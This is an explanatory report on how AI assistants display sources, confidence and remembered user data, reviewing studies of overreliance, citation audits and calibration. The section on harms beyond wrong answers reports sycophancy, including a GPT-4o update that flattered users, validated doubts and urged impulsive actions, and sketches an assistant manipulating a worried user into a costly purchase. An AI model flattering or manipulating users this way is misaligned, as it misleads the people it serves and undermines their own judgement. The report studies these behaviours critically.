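# Showing sources, uncertainty and stored user data in AI assistants

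## What do these interface choices show, and what are they meant to prevent?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that make these assistants also decide what appears around an answer. Many assistants show links to web pages or quoted passages so that users can check the answer (source display). Some use wording, labels or highlights to show how likely an answer is to be right (a confidence signal). Several keep information about each user from one chat to the next, and have a settings page where the user can view and delete some of it. Designers hope these features will help people catch mistakes, notice when something is steering them, and stay in control of their own decisions.

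### One answer, taken apart

Suppose a woman with a sore back asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood pressure tablets. The assistant advises her not to take it until she has spoken to her doctor, because it could harm her kidneys. It links to a page from the NHS, Britain's public health service, and adds that it is not certain, since the risk depends on which tablets she takes. A note under the answer shows that the assistant used a diagnosis of kidney disease, which she mentioned in a chat some months ago.

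The link gives her something to check. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* asks people on medicines for high blood pressure to tell their doctor before they start ibuprofen. This supports the advice but not the reason for it, because the page gives no reason, and it does not distinguish between blood pressure tablets. She would have to open the page to find that out, and look elsewhere to learn that reputable pages differ in how strict they are. *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, from the New Zealand health site Healthify, warns of kidney damage when people combine an anti-inflammatory painkiller with certain blood pressure drugs (ACE inhibitors or ARBs) and a diuretic. Choosing Wisely Canada tells anyone with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease not to take these painkillers at all.

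The statement of doubt is better than most because it gives the cause. The assistant does not know which tablets she takes, and she can check the box. If it said only "I may be wrong", she would have to guess whether the doubt came from what the assistant knows about her, the medical evidence, or the assistant's own reliability. Neither version shows how often the assistant is right when it uses those words, which is a matter of calibration.

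She learns from the memory note that the answer depends partly on her own history. If her doctor has since ruled out kidney disease, she can correct the record and ask again. But the note may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, warns that the list of sources under a personalised answer "may not show every factor that shaped a response." The same page explains that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write its web searches. In that case, the diagnosis could have affected which pages the assistant found, so the link would also depend on memory, even though it looks like a neutral reference.

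### Where an answer comes from

Each of the three displays corresponds roughly to a different ingredient of the answer. An assistant is built around a language model, a large network of numerical weights. Training on an enormous body of text adjusts those weights until the model predicts text well, and further training shapes how it responds to requests. When the model produces a sentence about ibuprofen from its weights, there is usually no single document behind it, so the maker has no exact source to link to. A confidence signal is a more natural display for such a sentence.

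The second ingredient is text that the software fetches from a web search or a database while answering. The software adds this text to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the assistant can then link to it. The model still draws on its weights as well as this text when it writes the answer. A link beside a sentence therefore shows only that the page was available, and a reader has to check whether the page supports the sentence. Many users may not realise this. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for people who build AI products, asks them to find out whether their users understand that these systems generate content and do not just retrieve it.

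Stored user data can also feed into an answer. OpenAI's help page lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and ChatGPT selects what seems relevant. Some of this data is stored as separate items, and some as a profile that the system keeps updating. A "memory sources" list shows the remembered items behind an answer, and a settings page lets users review the stored data as a whole.

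### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the usual distinction between trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. The two often occur together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

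Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Users can therefore err in two ways, by accepting incorrect outputs or by rejecting correct ones.

| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

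If the woman does have kidney disease and takes the ibuprofen anyway, that is underreliance. Believing the assistant would have been overreliance if it had told her that ibuprofen was harmless.

To help, a display has to lead people to accept more of an assistant's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. If links simply make people more inclined to believe the assistant, cases move from the right-hand column of the table to the left in both rows, so underreliance falls but overreliance rises. A warning that makes people generally suspicious has the opposite effect.

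Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Someone who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 95 times in 100 will be right 95 times, and will have overrelied on every single error. The basic table has another gap, too: a person who ends up agreeing with the assistant may have known the answer already. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a finer measure in 2023, which Raees and Papangelis describe. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Researchers look only at the informative cases:

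- relative AI reliance = (times the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (times the person began wrong and the advice was right)
- relative self-reliance = (times the person kept the right answer) ÷ (times the person began right and the advice was wrong)

If someone starts out wrong on 20 questions where the advice is right, and switches to the advised answer on 15 of them, their relative AI reliance is 0.75. If they start out right on 10 questions where the advice is wrong, and keep their answer on 4, their relative self-reliance is 0.4. This person usually follows good advice but also follows bad advice more often than not, and a single accuracy score could hide that.

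Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that met their criteria for measuring appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty had participants decide before seeing the advice. That order is good for measurement but somewhat unlike ordinary use, where people tend to ask an assistant because they have no answer yet. They stress that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely appropriately. A survey showing that users like a new link button would therefore not provide the data needed for the table above.

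### Harms that a correct answer does not rule out

An assistant can give accurate answers and still do harm. For example, if the company behind the painkiller answer had a deal with a drug maker, the assistant could use the woman's fear of kidney failure to sell her a costly alternative without saying anything false.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and gives the person facts and reasons to weigh. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.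 It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged.

Accounts of manipulation differ over how much secrecy matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains that this would be wrong because people cannot consent to influence they do not know about and may fail to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also allows for manipulation through emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities. The wider definition, which covers influence that either hides its purpose or exploits a weakness, seems more useful here because the two call for different remedies. Disclosing what an assistant is trying to achieve can end the secrecy but does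 not directly address the weakness. For example, a lonely person may go on talking to a chatbot even if they know its makers want to keep them talking.

Akbulut and colleagues also argue that the process of manipulation always wrongs the person, because it disregards their ability to decide for themselves, but that the outcome adds further harm only if the manipulation works and the result is bad for them. Across nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. So an interface that reduced these cues, or labelled them all, might not change people's decisions.

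Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If the woman had written that she had taken ibuprofen for years and was sure it was fine, a sycophantic assistant would have told her she was right. The best-known case followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the chats in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it, and it is hard to detect from satisfaction scores because users may well enjoy it.

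Another concern is unhealthy dependence, where lasting use of an assistant displaces a person's own judgement, skills or relationships to their harm. Heavy reliance is not harmful in itself. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave and accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company's guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, have included a section called "Respect real-world ties" since October 2025. The section discourages behaviour that could add to isolation or emotional reliance.

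This harm doesn't show up in the reliance table. A person could accept a thousand right answers, each counted in the top left cell, and still lose the ability to manage without them. Better products may make the problem worse. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more accurate and more personal in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could increase people's reliance on it.

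### Where the design advice came from

Much of today's advice on these displays predates chatbots like ChatGPT. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) presents 18 guidelines, drawn from 168 candidate recommendations in products, articles and research papers. The team, most of them at Microsoft, grouped the candidates into 35 concepts, cut the list to 20, and then cut it to 18 after trying it out on 13 products and features. Eight of the 18 correspond to principles that Eric Horvitz, one of the team, set out in 1999.

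Several of the guidelines read like a specification for the painkiller answer. Designers should make clear how well a system performs and why it did what it did. The system should remember recent interactions and learn from the user's behaviour, and the user should have global controls over what it monitors. The products of the time were navigation apps, photo organisers and music recommenders, and the example for the first of these guidelines is a recommender's phrase "we think you'll like". The team dropped "build trust" as too vague to design for, and "establish that the bot is not human" as too specific to one kind of product, though that kind became widespread within a few years.

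To check the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners look for them in 20 popular products. This tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant to designers. It did not measure whether people made better decisions when using products that followed them.

Microsoft researchers later addressed that question more directly. In *Overreliance on AI*, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) reviewed about 60 papers and observed that calls for human oversight make users "the last line of defense" against AI failures. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) drew three design goals from studies of what hinders appropriate reliance: give users a realistic picture of the system, signal when they should verify, and make verifying easier. In *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025)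 turned these goals into a procedure for product teams.

Meanwhile, AI products have gained more to show users. OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In June 2026 it launched a system that builds a picture of the user from many conversations in the background and has a summary page the user can review. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, records an October 2026 revision of the Model Spec that lists honesty, transparency and human agency among its core values and adds guidance on memory. It also records a November 2026 release that lets developers build tools that search a medical index and return cited findings, much like the answer about ibuprofen.

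Nearly all of these interface choices rest on the assumption that a better-informed user is better protected. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) argues that a user who sees only an output must either accept it on thin grounds or reject it without knowing how to correct it. A user who can also inspect the evidence can accept the answer, supply what is missing, or run the request again with corrections. The paper compares this to consulting an expert, where people expect data and reasons before they take a recommendation.

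The argument is plausible, but it describes what an attentive user could do. Microsoft warns in its own guide that many measures against overreliance can backfire, because explanations can raise trust even when they are incorrect, and the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. The link protects the woman with the sore back only if she notices it, opens it, understands the page and changes her mind in the right direction. To be protected from manipulation, she must also be able to resist an influence once she knows about it. And these displays would reduce unhealthy dependence only if seeing more clearly how an assistant works made people want to use it less, but they might just as easily use a clearer and more candid assistant more.

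## Do displayed sources help people catch wrong answers?

A displayed source can expose a wrong answer only if the link leads to a real page that bears on the claim and the reader looks at that page. Audits from 2026 found many links that don't lead to such a page, and most people don't open the links. Sources do help people who look at them, but less than one might hope.

### How a link comes to stand beside a sentence

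An assistant that cites web pages usually fetches some pages (retrieval) and writes an answer with their text in its input (generation). It also has to match pages to sentences (attribution). The model may insert the links as it writes, or separate software may look for suitable pages afterward.

In the second arrangement, the cited page played no part in producing the sentence, but the link looks the same to the reader. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built such a system for an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. ChatGPT answered a question, then the software searched Google for the finished answer and cited the top results.

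Google presents its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results, as based on retrieved pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, also describe them this way, and say they are designed so that a reader can trace every claim to a source. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found reason to doubt that overviews are written from the pages they cite. They graded overviews on health questions against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better support from their cited pages were no more accurate than the rest, and overviews with no links scored about as well as those with links. Gemini, Google's model, may write mostly from what it learned in training, or it may write the text first, with links added afterwards. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

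### Dead links and links to the wrong page

The most basic failure is a link to a page that does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in reply to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the system. The researchers then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all links led to pages that probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages missing from the archive.

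Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, gave links with apparently invented addresses more often than ordinary assistants with search did (10.7% of links against 4.8%). Of the two agents, Google's had a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, which was lower than that of most ordinary assistants. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent can cite only pages it has visited, while a model that composes an address itself may combine several real ones into a plausible fake.

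Medical links were also a problem in a second test, which used questions from 32 fields. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are older models, and current ones may do better.

Dead links are also the easiest failure to repair. The team wrote a short program that tests whether a link opens, and let the models run it while answering. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to under 1% for the other two models. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. The repair also depends on the model acting on the result, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

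A working link may still lead to a page that does not contain the claim. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches and split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims. They used automated checks to compare each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. About 11.0% of all claims failed, including 7.0% that appeared on none of the pages, 2.7% that contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% on which the pages disagreed with each other. The team could not read social media posts or videos. If those had supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3%.

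Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for the same product in September 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Their software found that only 47.1% of the statements it could check against a linked page were supported. The software was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a range of about 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview's advice to keep the child awake appeared on none of the cited pages.

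Roughly four in ten linked statements lacked support in the later audit, compared with one in ten in the earlier one. Subject matter does not explain the gap, since only about 5% of the health claims in the earlier audit failed, although that figure comes from just 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and the different judging software contributed. Question length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because their main conclusions also held for shorter questions. A difference in scoring may matter more. The earlier audit counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview contained it, whereas the later one seems to have considered only the pages linked to that statement. If so, the right page is often cited in the overview but behind a different link. The four-in-ten figure is therefore the relevant one for a reader who opens the link next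 to a sentence.

Support and accuracy were unrelated in the health audit, so even a reader who finds that a page does not support a sentence has learned little about whether the sentence is true. Links also do little to reveal omissions, such as a missing warning, because they are attached only to what the answer contains. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and errors for 11%.

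### Poor pages and one-sided choices

The linked page may support the sentence and still be a bad source. Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on criteria such as a named author with credentials and disclosure of funding. Pages cited in AI Overviews did slightly worse than the top five ordinary search results on four of six criteria. They came more often from commercial health publishers such as WebMD and less often from hospitals and government bodies. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible than the first page of results, but that page included a lot of social media. When they looked at only the top three or five results, the advantage disappeared or slightly reversed. The two audits therefore agree fairly well that the cited pages are about as good as the results people would have read first, or a little worse.

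A newer worry is that AI may have written the source as well as the answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants, and ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read. The shares differed widely:

| Assistant | Cited pages flagged as AI-generated |
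|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 27.8% |
| Google Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true shares are probably higher, because Pangram made no errors on 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. AI-written pages can be correct, but readers treat a source as a second opinion, and a page written by a similar model may repeat the assistant's mistake.

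One-sided selection of sources is the hardest failure to see, because every link may be sound. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search questions to several systems. GPT-4o-mini with web search took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works and 0.1% from social media and forums. For AI Overviews, the shares were about 10% and 8.5%. The summaries added to this skew, drawing more on Wikipedia than its share of the cited material would suggest and less on social media and sources with a negative tone. A reader who sees a forum among the links might wrongly assume that the answer reflects the complaints posted there. The study did not measure whether systems favour pages that agree with the user, which would be a more worrying bias.

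GPT-4o-mini also used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", with web search than without it. Some of that added confidence may be justified, since the model had more information, but it means that answers with sources also tend to sound more certain.

### How often people look

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and to judge the accuracy of the answers. The students received no instructions about the references. On every system, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of them. Activity was highest on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references had scored poorly for accuracy. The sample was very small,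 the systems date from July 2025, and mouse activity is a rough measure of attention. But the students had been told to assess accuracy, so they probably checked references more than people usually do.

Larger studies also found low rates of checking. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked the citations on 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though hovering over the citation number counted as checking. The rate may be far lower in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. People evidently check more when someone is watching. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 63.8% when 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, but only 25.8% in their online experiment.

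Users can also question an answer in their next message, without clicking a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of real conversations. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases. The rate varied widely between conversations, exceeding 70% of user replies in the most sceptical tenth of longer ones. The records do not show clicks or outside searches, so some users who appear to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere. However, a user who asks "are you sure?" is checking the claim with the same system that made it.

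In these conversations, software also detected phrases that appeal to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, but written-out web addresses in only 1.33%. The detector picked up many false matches, and the collections may have lost some links, but neither problem is large enough to explain the whole gap. Users were somewhat more likely to question an answer that included a link than one that didn't. That may only be because links appear on subjects people already argue about, but the result doesn't support the fear that links stop people from doubting answers.

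### What sources do to trust, and what they do to decisions

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on anything they liked, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. People were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Of those shown citations, some got relevant pages from Google, and others got pages left over from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five.

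Trust rose even with random citations, according to the paper's summary, but people trusted those answers less than answers with relevant citations. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 out of 10 for the checked answers and 7.73 for those without citations, a difference that could easily be chance). Irrelevant citations therefore seem to raise trust mainly when people don't check them, and people checked no citations for about nine in ten of the answers that had them. The experiment did not record whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them, so it cannot show that the extra trust led to worse decisions.

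Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They showed each person answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links at the end, some with both and some with neither. Participants then gave their own final answer.

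| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the team deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. An explanation made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own reduced overreliance by ten percentage points and underreliance by six.

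Real assistants, however, usually explain their answers rather than giving only an answer with links. When people saw both an explanation and sources (the last row), they still accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers. That is lower than the rate for an explanation without sources, but barely different from the rate with neither. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta had misled them.

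Most participants, 189 out of 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had clicked a link and 24.2% if they had not, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. Those who chose to click may have been more careful people anyway. But even they were wrong in almost two thirds of these cases, although the sources were all real and mostly accurate. The audits suggest that users of actual products are less likely to catch wrong answers.

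Contradictions in an explanation seemed to help people catch wrong answers without clicking anything. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave population figures that put Brazil at about half the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This result is tentative because there were only three self-contradictory explanations, and their contradictions were rather obvious.

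### Full text, passages or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, studied what happens when people do look at the sources. They gave 162 people details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. A third saw an explanation written by a language model. Participants' only task was to check the details, and the team discarded responses from people who had not opened the material.

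Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the small differences could be chance. But an overall score can hide overreliance, as it does here. If A is the share of answers people accepted, C the share they judged correctly, and exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then the share of right answers accepted is (A + C − 0.3) ÷ 1.4, and the share of wrong answers accepted is (A − C + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. The last two columns below are approximations calculated this way.

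| What people saw | Judged correctly | Accepted overall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

People shown the model's explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They were also the fastest, at 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33 for people shown passages and 46 for people shown the article. They rated the explanation no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the passages or the article, but they trusted the AI that produced the answers more than those groups did.

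The test put explanations at some disadvantage. The team asked the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations that gave the arguments for and against each answer might work better. But in everyday use, assistants also tend to justify the answer they have already given, and Kim and colleagues found that such explanations increased overreliance too.

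Passages were a reasonable compromise, but by this calculation people who saw them also rejected more right answers than people who saw the full article. The team suspects that people rejected answers they could not fully confirm from three paragraphs. Answers that drew on several parts of an article were harder for everyone to judge. People judged these clearly better with the full article than with the model's explanation, and perhaps better than with the passages.

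### Where to put the source

All nine assistants that Ouyang and Narechania examined put references in the text. Six also used a sidebar, five had a list at the foot of the answer, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference. The researchers didn't test which of these layouts helps people catch more errors, so comparing them means relying on experiments that also differed in other ways.

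A list of sources at the end of an answer is tidy, but readers have to work out which page goes with which claim. That is manageable with three links, as in the experiment with Theta, but in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, ChatGPT cited nearly 15 sources per answer on average. Rao and colleagues also found no sign that systems with more links had fewer dead ones; if anything, they had more.

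With an inline link, readers don't have to guess which source supports a claim, provided that the link points to the right page. But because the link ties a source to a specific claim, a mismatch is more misleading than it would be in a list. Hover previews make sources easier to check, and students hovered more often than they clicked, although some of the hovering may have been accidental mouse movement.

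Showing the source passage within the answer makes checking easiest, because the reader can see the evidence without leaving the answer. The Australian results favour this approach for simple facts. The passage has to be quoted directly, because a model's paraphrase would be similar to the model-written explanation, which was the least effective at exposing errors. It also needs a link to the full page, because software that looks for text resembling the answer may miss an exception two paragraphs further down.

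### A means of checking or a sign of credibility

A source helps readers check an answer when the page could contradict it and they see enough of the page to notice. Theta's sources could contradict its answers. Many participants looked no further than the link, but 45 wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. A page that software found by searching for the finished answer is a weaker check, because such a search tends to return pages that agree with the answer. A page written by AI may be an even weaker check.

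A link that nobody opens can still affect people, but only as a sign of credibility. This is not always harmful, because if an assistant is nearly always right, a little extra trust will mostly lead people to accept good answers. But the presence of a link helps people judge an answer's reliability only if answers with links are more reliable than answers without them, and in the health audit they were not.

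How much a displayed source helps also depends on the question. One page can be enough to check where a study took place, but it is rarely enough to check whether a treatment is wise for a particular person. If the NHS's sentence were shown under the advice, the woman with the sore back could confirm in a few seconds that she should speak to her doctor first, but she would not learn from it that other reputable pages are stricter.

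## Can an assistant tell how sure it should be?

People open so few links that it would help them to know which answers most need checking. Assistants have some of this information, and the better ones are usually more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. But the confidence they state is often too high, and a model whose confidence is accurate on one kind of question can be far off on another.

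### Four ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can record the probability of the token the model picks. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, while averaging them avoids penalizing answers for being long. The method takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) notes that closed models frequently return them, while Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, describe them as typically unavailable.

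The weakness of using the probability of an answer's words is that it applies to only one wording. If a model can phrase a familiar fact in ten ways, each may have a low probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning causes the opposite problem. A model that reasons first has typically settled on an answer before it writes the final version, so those words get a high probability even when they are wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, this inflated probability still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other signals they tried.

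A second method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If nine out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.9. This works with any model but takes several times as much computation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a version of this method was the most robust of the signals it evaluated. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) collected three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three extra answers repeated the original mistake. Outdated memory would cause the same problem. If the woman with the sore back no longer has a diagnosis of kidney disease, every repeated answer would still draw on the old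 record.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, with its answer or afterwards. In the trivia test, this worked better than agreement, but there were too few errors for a precise comparison. The number also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded it without changing its meaning, scores for the same answers moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. Models also favour a few high numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%.

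Researchers don't fully know what a model's stated confidence measures. It may reflect the token probabilities, or the model may evaluate its answer separately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence only partly overlaps with an internal measure, and suggests that both imperfectly reflect a richer signal inside the model.

Finally, developers can train a model to express uncertainty with words such as "probably". Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, converted the agreement among them into one of five confidence levels, and had other models write sentences that expressed each level. They then trained the original model on these sentences. This method needs no extra computation when someone uses the assistant, but it requires access to the model's weights. It also has the same flaws as the agreement score,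 so a model may learn to sound sure of a mistake it makes every time.

### What calibration measures, and what it misses

A well-calibrated assistant is right as often as its confidence implies: of every 100 answers it marks 70%, about 70 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

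ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an assistant marks 100 answers 90% and gets 72 of them right, and marks another 100 answers 60% and gets 57 right.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| **ECE** | | | | **0.105** |

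Most of the error comes from the answers the assistant seems surest of, which are the ones users are least likely to check.

An assistant that marks every answer 80% and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help the user decide which answers to check. Wang and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The assistant that always says 80% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The assistant in the table scores about 0.58, so its confidence scores are slightly more useful for deciding what to check, even though its calibration is worse.

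*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and gave a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly formulated. The model's probabilities for the remaining 87 implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

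| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, which is very poor, but the ranking score was 0.714. A mathematician could reasonably have used the confidence values to choose which conjectures to try first, but not as estimates of the chance of success. Some of the nine solutions shared a method, so the ranking result rests on fewer than nine independent successes. Predicting the outcome of long research is probably also harder than judging a finished answer.

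### How well recent models judge themselves

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy can vary widely between tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In the question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Nearly all its answers fell in the top confidence band, so the scores were of little use in deciding which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident on the portraits and close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident, on the questions.

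How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends partly on the task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that, among specialised models that check text for false statements, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. Two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 points. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing an author's age, confidence was unrelated or inversely related to correctness for five of six models. A good calibration score on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be reliable when it gives medical advice.

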